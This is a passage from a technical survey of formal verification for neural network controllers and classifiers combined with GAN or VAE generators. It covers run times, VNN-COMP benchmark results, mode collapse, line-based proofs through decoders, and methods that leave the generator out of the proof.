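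Because the one-step method proved no cells on the convolutional version, Cai and colleagues infer that the older method, whose bounds are looser, would also prove none. The images in that version are only eight times as large as those in the taxiing study, although the abstract mentions the failure alongside a 24-fold increase. On the transformer version, the one-step method proved 390 cells, and they report no result for the older method. The failure therefore reflects short control periods and coarse cells more than the number of pixels.

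Slowing the controller makes the proof easier because the state changes more in each step and rounding matters less. The share of undecided cells falls from 38.7% at 20 decisions per second to 3.5% at five. But slowing the controller also changes how the car behaves, and simulation found collisions in 4.4% more cells with the slowest controller.

The transformer row is almost the same as the convolutional row at the same rate, so using the larger network reduced precision only slightly here. One likely reason is that the latent region is very small. Each of the four latent variables stays within 0.01 of zero, but the generator is designed for latent variables drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a random draw would land in that box about four times in a billion. The proof covers a wide range of distances and speeds, but hardly any variation in the appearance of the scene. In the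 taxiing study, by contrast, the box covers 64% of the latent square used in training.

### Run times

The larger network took far more time. The preprint gives these totals for all cells, in hours on a single machine. They are approximate because the experiments ran on several machines with different processors.

| Method | Taxiing | Braking, convolutional | Braking, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
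| 1-step | 51 | 125 | 2,631 |
| 2-step | 3,955 | 169 | 3,113 |
| 3-step | not run | 374 | 3,609 |

The one-step method took about 11 seconds per cell for taxiing, 45 seconds for the convolutional braking system and 16 minutes for the transformer. The three-step transformer analysis would take about 150 days on one machine.

Unrolling a second step multiplied verification time by 77 for the taxiing system, but by only 1.3 for the convolutional braking system. The taxiing networks are much smaller, so the difference probably comes from the verifiers rather than the size of the networks. An exact method has to analyze every linear piece of the network, and the number of pieces multiplies when one copy feeds into the next. Bound propagation goes through each extra copy once per case, but gives looser bounds. Exact analysis of even one step was infeasible for a GAN with convolutions or attention.

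The number of cells is a separate problem, because a third state variable with 100 slices would raise it from 10,000 to a million. At 45 seconds per cell, the convolutional system would then need about 12,500 hours, or nearly a year and a half, even if each query were no harder. Cai and colleagues also list larger latent ranges, more latent variables, sharper images and video generators as changes that today's verifiers could not handle.

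### The competition benchmark

These studies each tested their own choice of verifier. The annual competition VNN-COMP, first run in 2020, lets independent teams attempt the same queries. Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak proposed its 2023 conditional-GAN benchmark. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the benchmarks that teams entered that year, and it was still running in 2026.

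Unusually, the GAN's own discriminator estimates the distance of the generated vehicle. It also outputs a realism score. The generator takes the requested distance and four latent variables as inputs. The property concerns only the distance estimate. If the requested distance lies in a given small range, the estimated distance must lie in a slightly larger range with the same centre. If the property is violated, the generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place or the discriminator may have estimated its distance incorrectly.

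According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 edition has eight networks and 21 queries, with a total time limit of six hours, or about 17 minutes per query on average. The networks, which include convolutional and transformer designs, have 500,000 to 68 million parameters. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give the image sizes as 32 × 32 and 64 × 64.

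In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT each decided all 21 queries, with 9 proofs and 12 counterexamples. PyRAT did so without a graphics processor. The exact verifier nnenum decided 17, with 7 proofs, and NNV decided 16, with 5 proofs. SobolBox scored 19, but its nine "proofs" are based on sampling, which does not guarantee that they are correct.

The best result in 2026 was 20 of 21, with one fewer proof, and NNV's result fell from 16 to 11. These declines may not mean that the tools got worse, because the competition asks proposers to generate queries from a random seed, so the queries may differ between years, and the 2026 organisers also changed the rules for accepting counterexamples. The leading tools solved nearly all of the benchmark in both years, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

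The taxiing network is even easier to verify. The LinearizeNN benchmark tests whether the composed network's output stays within a margin of a simple linear model over small input regions. In 2025, six of the seven tools, even SobolBox, solved all 60 queries, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

A near-perfect score over small ranges is not yet a proof about a whole system. The leading verifiers can often answer a single query about a GAN with millions of parameters, but a closed-loop proof needs thousands of such answers, with bounds tight enough to chain them together. At 17 minutes per query, one pass over the 10,000 braking cells would take about 119 days.

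### What if the generator leaves images out?

GAN training rewards a generator for making images that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones, and a generator can do this while making only a few kinds of image. This problem, called mode collapse, is a serious objection to using GANs in proofs, because a proof over the generator's images does not cover any kind of image the generator never makes.

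Katz and colleagues ran into this problem when, besides the generator that learned by imitation, they trained another of the same size adversarially against the discriminator from the convolutional GAN. It appeared to produce only views from between the painted dashes of the centreline, and they discarded it. A proof based on it would not have covered any view with a dash beside the aircraft, which occurs repeatedly as an aircraft rolls down the runway.

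Mode collapse also makes verification easier. In the extreme case, the generator ignores its latent variables and produces one fixed image for each state. With no variation in appearance to cover, the verifier computes tighter bounds and proves more cells safe. Choosing between two GANs by the number of cells proved safe therefore tends to favor the worse one. Counterexamples are still informative, because a realistic image that makes the controller fail is a real problem whatever else the generator omits.

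The distance measure that Katz and colleagues use to compare generators can expose such gaps. For each training image, a verifier computes the distance by searching the whole latent region at that image's aircraft state. A large distance therefore shows that the generator cannot make anything close to that image, which random sampling could only suggest.

The imitating generator had smaller distances overall. Its worst case, at the edge of the state space, was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. The collapsed generator's worst case was missing large parts of a centreline dash. Narrowing the latent range to between −0.8 and 0.8 did not noticeably reduce the imitating generator's coverage. Cai and colleagues show real and generated images side by side but do not measure coverage this way for the braking system. That system's narrow latent box would exclude most of the generator's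 variety even if training had captured every mode.

The average can be good even if the generator omits something rare. If 1% of the training images showed skid marks and the generator never drew any, 99% of the images could still have a close match. The measure also depends on the training set, so images from 200 metres of one simulated runway cannot show that the generator lacks rain or dusk. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

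They also suggest combining the generator with pixel noise, which could close part of the gap. Suppose every training image lies within distance r of some generated image for the same state. A proof that the controller behaves correctly on g(z) + δ, for every z in the latent region and every δ of length at most r, would then cover all the training images. But the noise adds 128 inputs to the original four, which rules out splitting every input. Also, r must be large enough to cover the training image farthest from its closest generated match. A radius of 1 already allows one pixel to change from black to white, and the controller may actually fail on some of the resulting images.

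## Is the decoder of a variational autoencoder easier to verify?

Being part of a VAE does not in itself make a decoder easier to verify. A verifier takes a network's layers, their fixed weights and a region of inputs, and does not use information about how the network was trained. The same tools therefore work on a decoder and a GAN generator with the same layers. For example, *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) applies one zonotope method to both VAE and convolutional GAN architectures. The method bounds the generator's Lipschitz constant, the most that the image can change per unit of change in the latent vector.

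The 2020 preprint by Mirman and colleagues comes closest to a controlled comparison. They trained four autoencoders on celebrity photographs of 64 × 64 pixels. Two were VAEs, with 32 and 64 latent variables. The other two had the same latent sizes, but their decoders learned adversarially, as a GAN generator does. The verifier took between 30 and 50 seconds to follow one line through each model's latent space, and the fastest run was on an adversarial model. One photograph per model is thin evidence, but VAE training did not appear to make the proof faster.

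Training does affect which images the decoder can produce. The VAE loss penalizes every badly reconstructed training image, so a VAE is less likely than a GAN to omit a whole kind of image. However, its images are usually blurry, because the decoder tends to average over details that the latent vector does not determine. A blurry decoder may also be easier to verify, since Mirman and colleagues observe that better generative models break a latent line into more pieces. Fast verification can therefore be a sign of a poor generator, as it can with mode collapse in GANs.

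The output layer also does not make one model easier to verify than the other, because verifiers relax the S-shaped curves of sigmoid and tanh in much the same way. Either model is easier to verify without such curves.

### A region around a real photograph

The encoder is the main practical advantage of a VAE. With a GAN, verifying a classifier around a particular photograph requires first searching for a latent vector that reproduces the photograph. An encoder supplies one directly, and the designer can then place Z around it. The encoder runs before the proof starts, so its size doesn't add to the verifier's work. Its random draw plays no part in the proof because the query covers every z in Z.

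With an encoder, it also takes little computation to check how closely the decoder can match a training image. Encoding and then decoding the image gives a reconstruction, and the distance between the image and its reconstruction is an upper limit on the distance from the image to the nearest one the decoder can produce. Katz and colleagues had to search the latent region of their GAN to find the distance to the nearest image.

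Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, measure the gap between real and reconstructed images by its effect on the controller. They aim for a decoder whose reconstructions change the controller's output by only about 1%. This is arguably a better target than pixel distance, since a blurred tree doesn't matter if the steering stays the same. But the change is measured on collected images, so it isn't bounded for others.

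Even with an encoder, the region surrounds the reconstruction of the photograph, so the proof may not cover the photograph itself.

### Following a line through the decoder

Mirman and colleagues trace a line segment in latent space, such as one along which a generated head turns, through the decoder and the classifier. They call the method ApproxLine in their preprint and GenProve in the published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021). The figures below come from the preprint.

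An affine layer maps a straight segment to another straight segment. A ReLU layer bends the segment only where a unit switches on or off. The method therefore cuts the segment at these points, applies the layer to the ends of each piece and joins the results with straight lines. After each layer, it has a chain of straight pieces that contains exactly the values the layer can output for inputs on the original segment.

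The chain can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Mirman and colleagues note that this matters more for decoders than for classifiers, because a good decoder has to bend the line a lot to produce varied images. ApproxLine keeps the chain manageable by giving up some exactness. When a chain has more than 1,000 points, the method encloses runs of short neighbouring pieces in boxes before the next convolutional layer and passes the boxes on by interval arithmetic. It keeps the longer pieces exact.

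A box around a few short pieces adds little slack because the points on those pieces were already close together. The union of pieces and boxes also need not be convex, so it can exclude the pixel-by-pixel average of the two ends.

The method can also bound probabilities. Each piece has a weight equal to the share of the original latent segment it represents. Cutting a piece splits its weight among the parts in proportion to their lengths, and boxing several pieces adds their weights.

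Mirman and colleagues illustrate this with a chain in two dimensions that runs through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). Its four pieces have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A ReLU layer replaces negative values with zero, so the method halves the two pieces whose first coordinate crosses zero, which gives six pieces. It then encloses the first five in one box of weight 0.6, where the first coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 2 and 4.5. The piece from (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2) stays exact and keeps its weight.

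Suppose the classifier is right wherever y₂ > y₁. This condition holds everywhere in the box and on the first 70% of the exact piece, so the classifier is right on 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88 of the latent segment. This figure is exact even though the box is an approximation.

Suppose the label is right only where y₂ > y₁ + 1.5. This condition holds on 40% of the exact piece, which contributes 0.16. It holds in only part of the box, and the method no longer stores where in the box its weight of 0.6 lies, so the box could contribute anything from 0 to 0.6. The guaranteed range is therefore 0.16 to 0.76, while the true share is about 0.73. The width of the range equals the weight of the box that the condition cuts through, so the bounds are narrow only if such boxes carry little weight.

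### The test on celebrity faces

For their main test, Mirman and colleagues used 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same celebrity with the same labels. An attribute detector with 24,676 neurons judged 40 properties, such as baldness. The verifier had to bound the fraction of the line between the two photographs on which the detector's answer stayed the same as at the start. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and 32 latent variables and was one of those trained adversarially, so the best-known speed result for an autoencoder comes from a decoder trained much like a GAN generator.

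ApproxLine produced bounds less than 0.002 apart on average, in under 30 seconds, on a single consumer graphics card. None of the alternatives came close:

- The exact version, without boxes, often ran out of memory.
- Random sampling often reached the 60-second limit before its range was equally narrow. It also offered only 99.99% confidence, while ApproxLine's bounds are certain.
- A fast hybrid of zonotopes and boxes finished first but proved nothing.

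Two more precise zonotope methods did not fit in the graphics card's memory, so Mirman and colleagues tried them on handwritten digits, with a VAE decoder of the same size and a detector of 23,820 neurons. These methods proved nothing either. The exact version finished all 100 pairs this time, although it took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. This suggests that the convexity of zonotopes was a greater obstacle than the size of the networks.

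Mirman and colleagues also used the method to examine single photographs. At least 32 of the classifier's 40 answers provably stayed correct as a head turned. When they moved a face's latent vector along a line in the direction that adds a moustache, 30 answers provably stayed the same, including those for "bald" and "young". The answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line, though adding a moustache arguably should change that answer.

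### What a line leaves out

A line in a 32-dimensional latent space has no volume, so a random latent vector has zero probability of landing on it. The 83.5% applies only to points on one line through one face, and it could be quite different for another face or a slightly different moustache. A proof along the line also does not cover the same head turn under different lighting, unless the lighting varies along that line too.

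In principle, verification along a line in latent space can be extended to a thin tube around it. If the classifier's score stays above a margin m along the line, and the composed network has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the score is positive for every latent vector within m/L of the line. Jordan and Dimakis's method could provide the Lipschitz bound for the generator. But multiplying separate bounds for the generator and the classifier usually overestimates the composed network's Lipschitz constant, so the tube may be very narrow.

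A line between two encoded photographs may also change more than the designer intended, because nothing in the training forces the path from a face to its mirror image to change only the angle of the head. Yuan and colleagues criticise this kind of interpolation. Their 2023 framework, GCERT, represents each change as a direction in latent space and requires independence and continuity. Independence means that moving in one direction changes one aspect of the image, such as whether the eyes are open, without changing the others. Continuity means that the aspect changes gradually, so a latent segment includes the intermediate stages.

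A segment with both properties precisely describes a single change and takes little computation to analyse. Yuan and colleagues report that a complete proof over a segment takes polynomial time, compared with exponential time in general, although the polynomial's degree still depends on the number of layers.

GCERT also avoids the S-shaped output layer by replacing the sigmoid or tanh with clipping, which keeps a pixel x between 0 and 1 by computing max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). This uses only ReLUs, so the network stays piecewise affine and an exact verifier can handle it. The generators in the study are GANs, so neither the conditions nor the clipping requires a VAE.

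### Proofs over whole latent regions

*Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) was an early attempt to verify a full region. Its decoder generates a 16 × 16 image of a lane marking from the vehicle's distance from the line and angle to the line. A second network uses the image to estimate the distance. The property to verify is that the estimate is within 25 centimetres of the true distance.

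The decoder had only two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs and a sigmoid output, and the estimator had only one hidden layer of 64 tanh units. Serrano and colleagues used dReal, a general-purpose solver that accepts sigmoids and tanh and splits boxes of possible values until they reach a chosen precision. They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells. Checking them took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at once. The solver proved the property for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided.

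In this experiment, the decoder was an ordinary network that learned to draw an image from its labels. For a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues trained a conditional VAE on images in which the line sometimes had a gap, and a single latent variable came to control the size of the gap. They had to limit the encoder's capacity because otherwise changing the latent variable also changed the view of the road, and a counterexample would not have corresponded to a definite distance and angle.

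With the tolerance relaxed to 50 centimetres, the solver proved 89 of 242 cells, refuted 88 and left 65 undecided. The estimator and the range of positions also differed from the first experiment, so it is unclear how much of the drop in the success rate is due to the latent variable.

These run times are better evidence about the solver than about decoders. A year later, Katz and colleagues covered 16,384 cells with a larger ReLU generator and a verifier designed for neural networks.

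### Conditional decoders with sigmoid outputs

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, made fuller use of what an autoencoder offers. Their conditional VAE takes a clean image x and eight latent variables, and outputs a changed version of x, for example a sheared digit or a foggy photograph. A separate "prior" network computes a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for the latent variables from the clean image. The set of images to verify is

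{ G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

where G is the decoder. Since x is a fixed photograph, μ(x) and σ(x) are constants, and the verifier has only eight free inputs. The centre of this region is the average change and not the clean image, so for shear it is a digit that already leans.

Some theory supports the choice of model. Wu and colleagues cite a result by Wong and Kolter that if a conditional VAE's training loss is low enough, each real changed image lies, with high probability, close to one that the decoder can produce from a latent vector near the centre. They add that these conditions may not hold in practice.

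The decoder ends in one sigmoid per output value, which means 784 for a digit and 3,072 for a small colour photograph. A pair of straight lines around a sigmoid can be very loose. For an input range from −4 to 4, one standard choice of lines allows a pixel whose input is 0 to take any brightness between 0.09 and 0.91, although its true brightness is 0.5. Wu and colleagues therefore tighten the lines only where a failed proof shows that it would help:

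1. Enclose every sigmoid between two lines and keep the ReLUs exact.
2. Ask Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, for a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds.
3. If there is one, compare its pixel values with the true sigmoids. If they agree, the counterexample is real.
4. If they disagree, the counterexample is an artefact of the loose lines. Add a bound made of two straight pieces that touches the sigmoid at the offending input and rules out the false value, then return to step 2.

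The method adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round. Giving every sigmoid a finer bound from the start worked less well because it made each query harder for Marabou.

Wu and colleagues measured the largest δ that each method could prove within 20 minutes, averaged over 100 images. For their smallest pair of digit networks, linear bounds reached 0.104, searching over the ReLUs' on and off cases raised this to 0.139, and refining the sigmoids raised it to 0.157. Refinement increased the average time from 8 seconds to 84. The search over ReLUs contributed more than the refinement in all ten pairs of networks. Sigmoid outputs loosen the proof, but the ReLUs seem to have been the greater problem even in these shallow decoders.

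The next table shows for how many of 100 images the method proved that the classifier's label stays correct. The digit decoder had one hidden layer of 400 units, and the classifier had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units.

| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Digits | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
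| Digits | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Colour photographs | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Colour photographs | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Colour photographs | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Colour photographs | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

For the digits, the numbers fall most steeply for changes that move strokes from one pixel to another, which probably switch more units on and off than changes in brightness do. Loose bounds are not the only possible cause of a low number. The digit classifier labelled only 71.6% of sheared test images correctly, so some proofs are probably missing because the property is false.

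The regions are also small. Eight latent variables drawn from the prior network's distribution would all fall within 0.5 standard deviations of the mean about once in 2,200 draws, and within 0.1 standard deviations less than twice in a billion. Most of the shears or fogs the decoder can produce therefore lie outside even the largest region in the table. Values of δ are also not comparable across decoders, because each model scales δ by its own σ(x).

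Wu and colleagues also compared ways of training the digit classifier against shear. Two general-purpose methods gave similar accuracy on sheared test images, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier proved one classifier robust on 37.0% of 500 images and the other on 73.8%. Accuracy on sampled images therefore poorly predicted how often robustness could be proved. A method that used the learned changes in training did best, with 96.5% accuracy and robustness proved on 86.6% of images.

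The Marabou team later submitted the same kind of query, for shear, to the annual competition. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists these queries among its benchmarks, and Brix and colleagues list them again for 2024. α,β-CROWN can now split sigmoids directly, which gives it another way to remove the slack that Wu and colleagues had to remove by refinement.

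### Latent polytopes for steering controllers

Parameshwaran and Wang apply a VAE to vehicles that steer by camera. They collected images from a driving simulator, reduced them to 80 × 64 greyscale pixels and trained a VAE with eight latent variables, whose prior is a mixture of 16 Gaussian distributions. Their method, SEVIN, then builds a latent region for each range of steering actions. It takes the latent vectors of images that belong to that range, keeps those within two standard deviations of their mean, and forms their convex hull, a flat-faced shape called a convex polytope. The query is whether the controller's output stays in the range for every latent vector in the polytope.

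Parameshwaran and Wang tested two controllers, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18, on five properties each. One property is that the controller never steers left anywhere in the region for right turns. α,β-CROWN proved all ten cases, taking between 0.37 and 0.82 seconds for each. Parameshwaran and Wang then trained further VAEs on images with altered brightness or motion blur. The verifier proved 45 of the 50 queries on these, each in under two seconds. They label the other five "UNSAT", which they define as any case where the tool does not show that the property holds, so some of the five may be undecided rather than false.

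These times are far shorter than those of Serrano and colleagues or Wu and colleagues, even though the networks are much larger. Better software and hardware explain part of the difference. The problem may also be easier, because the images contain little besides lane markings and a property about the sign of the steering angle may hold by a wide margin.

Parameshwaran and Wang also ran α,β-CROWN on the controllers alone, with a separate range for each pixel. This took between 3.2 and 5.0 seconds per property, roughly ten times as long as the latent query. They attribute the difference to the number of inputs, which falls from 5,120 pixels to eight latent variables. The latent query is quick, but it doesn't give the same guarantee as the pixel query, because it covers a set of decoded images rather than a box of pixel values.

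The meaning of the guarantee depends on which images the polytope contains. Even if all the latent vectors used to build it belong with the same range of actions, it can contain points that decode to images that belong with other actions. Parameshwaran and Wang argue that it cannot, because every point in it is a weighted average of those vectors. But suppose that left bends in sunlight form one cluster in latent space and left bends in shade another, with straight roads in between. A mixture of Gaussians makes such separate clusters quite possible. The convex hull of the left bends then includes straight roads, and a controller that correctly drives straight on them would fail the query. More worryingly, a controller that wrongly steers left on them would pass.

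In proving that verifying the composed network is equivalent to verifying the controller on decoded images, they also claim that the decoder maps the latent polytope to a corresponding polyhedral region of images and is a "bijective linear mapping" within these regions. This is generally false for a ReLU decoder, which is affine on each of finitely many pieces of the polytope and maps each piece to its own polytope. The union of these image polytopes can bend at every join and need not be convex.

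The two-pixel generator from earlier is a counterexample because it maps a straight segment, which is a convex polytope, to an L-shaped path, which is not convex. The map also need not be one-to-one, since a decoder with the single output max(0, z) maps every z between −1 and 0 to the same dark image. Parameshwaran and Wang's decoder also ends in a sigmoid, so even the separate pieces of its image set are generally curved.

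The equivalence still holds for any decoder D and controller F, even if the decoded images don't form a convex set. The smallest output of F over all decoded images equals the smallest output of the composed network over the latent polytope, since both range over the same values F(D(z)). α,β-CROWN needs a simple input region, and the latent polytope is one. The mistake would matter if someone computed a convex set of images from the decoder and verified the controller on that set alone. The proof would still be sound if the set contained every decoded image, but verification could fail because the set might also contain blends that the decoder never produces.

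## What does a deeper generator cost, and can the proof leave it out?

Hanspal and Lomuscio measured how depth affects verification by changing the decoder in front of a fixed classifier, which labels celebrity photographs as male or female. They took 100 pairs of photographs that differ by a flip of the head. For each pair, they used VeriNet, a verifier based on linear programming, to try to prove that the label stays the same along the line between the two in latent space. Every decoder came from a VAE with 32 latent variables.

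They measured image quality with Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features a standard network extracts from generated and real images. Lower scores are better.

| Image size | Decoder | Activations | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | Small | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 218.6 |
| 64 × 64 | Deeper | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 107.4 |
| 64 × 64 | ResNet-18 | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | 89.6 |
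| 128 × 128 | Small | 86,000 | 59 | 41 | 0 | 264 |
| 128 × 128 | Deeper | 100,000 | 66 | 22 | 12 | 223 |
| 128 × 128 | ResNet-18 | 475,000 | 0 | 21 | 79 | 124 |

The activation counts cover everything the verifier analyzed, so they probably include the classifier. The larger images also came with a larger classifier (72,000 ReLUs instead of 6,000), so the table does not isolate the effect of resolution.

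At 64 × 64, the deeper decoder halved the FID of the small one and left seven queries undecided, but the mean time per proof rose from 6.8 to 22.3 seconds. The ResNet-18 decoder lowered the FID by another 18 points, but the verifier could no longer prove anything. More time would probably not have helped much, because the verifier apparently already had about thirteen times as long per query as with the deeper decoder. Undecided queries took 802 seconds on average with the ResNet-18 decoder and 64 with the deeper one, which suggests time limits of 800 and 60 seconds.

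Refutations were less affected, because a refutation needs only one bad latent vector. The 42 counterexamples mean that no verifier could have proved more than 58 of these queries. A better decoder can make more queries true. The small decoder produced more counterexamples than the deeper one at both resolutions, perhaps because the classifier mislabels blurry faces.

Average pixel error was 0.053 for the deeper decoder at 64 × 64 and 0.051 for the ResNet-18 one, so a designer using that measure would see almost no benefit from the larger network and miss most of this trade-off. Because the experiment trained only one decoder of each size, it shows only that the verifier stopped finding proofs somewhere between 27,000 and 200,000 activations. That limit applies to one verifier running on a 24-core processor, and newer tools on graphics processors may well raise it.

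### Moving the latent space into the classifier

Hanspal and Lomuscio leave the decoder out of the proof by defining the latent region inside the classifier. They split the classifier f into its early layers b, which turn an image x into a list of features, and its last layers h, which turn the features into a label, so that f(x) = h(b(x)). They then add an encoding head e, a small invertible network, usually a single layer, that maps the features to a latent vector. They train a decoder to turn that vector back into an image, as in an ordinary VAE.

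For a latent region Z, the verifier has to prove that

h(e⁻¹(z)) ∈ Y for every z in Z.

The inverted head turns each latent vector into exactly one list of features, and the last layers classify it. The verifier skips the decoder and the early layers, which leaves between 64 and 1,300 activations to analyze for the 64 × 64 faces, depending on where the head is attached. Attaching the head earlier makes the latent vector longer and leaves more layers to verify.

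| Latent variables | Activations | Proved | Refuted | Mean time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0.4 s |
| 64 | 192 | 94 | 6 | 0.5 s |
| 192 | 576 | 88 | 12 | 1.1 s |
| 392 | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 2.7 s |

The verifier left no query undecided. The decoders' FID scores were between 102 and 114, about as good as the deeper decoder's in the first experiment. A better decoder would not have slowed the proof. At 128 × 128, the method proved 95 or 96 of 100 queries in at most 1.9 seconds on average. With the larger classifiers ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, it proved between 92 and 96 of 100 queries on faces, traffic signs and rendered objects.

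The attachment point also affects training. A classifier's last features may have lost information that the decoder needs to produce the image. Earlier features keep more of it but give a longer latent vector, and Hanspal and Lomuscio found it harder to train a long vector so that particular variables control particular changes.

### What a proof about features covers

The proof applies to every image x for which e(b(x)) lies in Z. Inverting the head recovers the features of such an image exactly, so h(e⁻¹(e(b(x)))) = h(b(x)) = f(x). In one respect this is better than a proof about generated images, because it covers real photographs, including the two at the ends of the line, even if the decoder cannot reproduce them.

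It is hard to know which other photographs the proof covers. Suppose there are two features, the head e leaves them unchanged, and the classifier outputs "female" whenever the second feature is below 1. A woman facing left has features (0, 0), and the same woman facing right has features (2, 0). The second feature is zero along the whole line between them, so the proof succeeds. But the early layers might give the woman facing forwards the features (1, 3), which the classifier labels "male". Those features are not on the line, so the proof does not cover the misclassified photograph. A decoder that generated the forward-facing view would have exposed the mistake.

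The method is fast on deep classifiers because it does not check what the early layers output for an image of a turned head, and those layers make up most of a ResNet-18.

The two experiments used the same image pairs. With the ResNet-18 decoder, the verifier refuted 42 of the 100 queries at 64 × 64. With the 32-variable encoding head, it proved 99. So for at least 41 pairs, the classifier's label provably stays the same along the line in feature space but changes for some generated image between the same two photographs. Some of those images may be unrealistic, so the classifier may not be at fault in all 41 cases. Still, the encoding head's high share of proofs comes partly from checking a different property.

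Hanspal and Lomuscio anticipate the objection that the network under test helps to define its own specification. They reply that the early layers and the encoding head together act as an encoder, as in any VAE, and that using the inverted head takes less computation than generating an image and extracting its features. On this view, their query is equivalent to the usual one. The argument works if e⁻¹(z) is close to b(g(z)), where g is the decoder.

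Their check on counterexamples tests that condition. When the verifier finds a latent vector that the last layers misclassify, they decode it and run the whole classifier on the resulting image. The whole classifier also failed in 85% of cases for traffic signs, 70% for small pictures of clothing, and only 34% for faces. The figure for faces is rough because each encoding head produced at most 12 counterexamples in 100 queries, but it suggests that, for faces, the inverted head often does not match the features of the decoded image.

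A short gradient search starting from the false counterexample usually finds a real one nearby. This raises the share of valid counterexamples to 100% for faces, 96% for clothing and 92% for traffic signs. On faces, the search took a median of about 3 steps, compared with 174 from an ordinary starting point. The method is therefore good for finding failures, but proofs can't be checked in a similar way because a successful proof provides no particular image to decode.

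Their other reply concerns changes that a generator fails to render, such as adding glasses. If a photograph with glasses has the same features as one without, the classifier treats them alike. This is correct, but it does not help with photographs whose features fall outside Z.

Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that they do not solve the problem of an encoder that maps images to the wrong place. They measure it by encoding images at intermediate poses and computing how far the encodings lie from the line. The distances were mostly small compared with those for an untrained latent space, but the proof does not cover an image whose encoding is only near the line.

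A region with some width would cover such images, but the method did much worse on these regions, even though it leaves out the decoder. When all 32 latent variables could vary at once, the largest range it could verify was 0.01 in each direction, and it did so for fewer than 10% of queries.

### Other ways to leave out the generator

Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, had already skipped image generation by giving the classifier and the generator a common encoder. The classifier's remaining layers take the latent vector as input, so nothing has to be inverted. Training optimizes for correct labels, good images, and correct labels in the worst case over a range of latent vectors. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the classifier tolerated pixel changes 25% larger than one trained against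 pixel noise, at the same verified accuracy of 88%. However, the method needs a classifier trained this way from the start, and auditors often receive one that is already trained.

Their system also checks each new image after deployment by encoding it and testing whether the latent value lies in an approved range. In principle, this shows which photographs a proof covers. But the approved range is computed from the mean and standard deviation of the ranges proved around individual training images, so a new image can fall inside it without falling inside any range that the verifier proved.

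Another approach is to analyze the generator once and replace it with a box, which is a range for each output value. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) does this for a generator that produces interference on a communication link. A mixed-integer program bounds each noise value, and the verifier checks the rest of the system over all noise within those bounds. The proof covers everything the generator can produce, but some counterexamples use noise that the generator cannot produce, so the method checks each one against the generator. A box can plausibly describe noise, but it would be far too loose for images of a turning head.

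Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, use no image generator at all. Their classifiers turn images and text into vectors of length 1, called embeddings, and choose the label whose text embedding is closest to the image's. Two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane. The method rotates the part of the image embedding that lies in this plane from one description towards the other, and leaves the rest unchanged. At angle θ, the difference between the scores of two labels has the form

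A cos θ + B sin θ + C,

where A, B and C are constants for a given image. Trigonometry then gives the exact angles at which the label changes, without relaxation or splitting. In one example, the label stays "gyoza" until 77% of the way along the chosen range and then becomes "samosa".

This is exact as a statement about embeddings. It doesn't show that a photograph of a more triangular gyoza would have the rotated embedding, because the method never analyzes the network that encodes images. Yang and colleagues illustrate the change with the most similar photographs from a dataset, but the proof does not depend on them.

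### Generators built to be verified

The alternative is to keep the generator in the proof and make it easier to analyze. Katz and colleagues did this by training a simpler network, with about a twelfth as many parameters, to imitate their convolutional GAN. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) later measured both networks against held-out runway images and found them about equally faithful.

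Training can also penalize properties that slow the verifier. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) penalizes each unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input range [L, U] crosses zero, by the smaller of −L and U. It also cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons and considerably sped up exact verification. These methods target general networks, and they could make a generator's outputs less varied. If every ReLU were stable over a latent line, the generator would be affine there, so a line that had shown a head turning would instead show a cross-fade between the images at its two ends.

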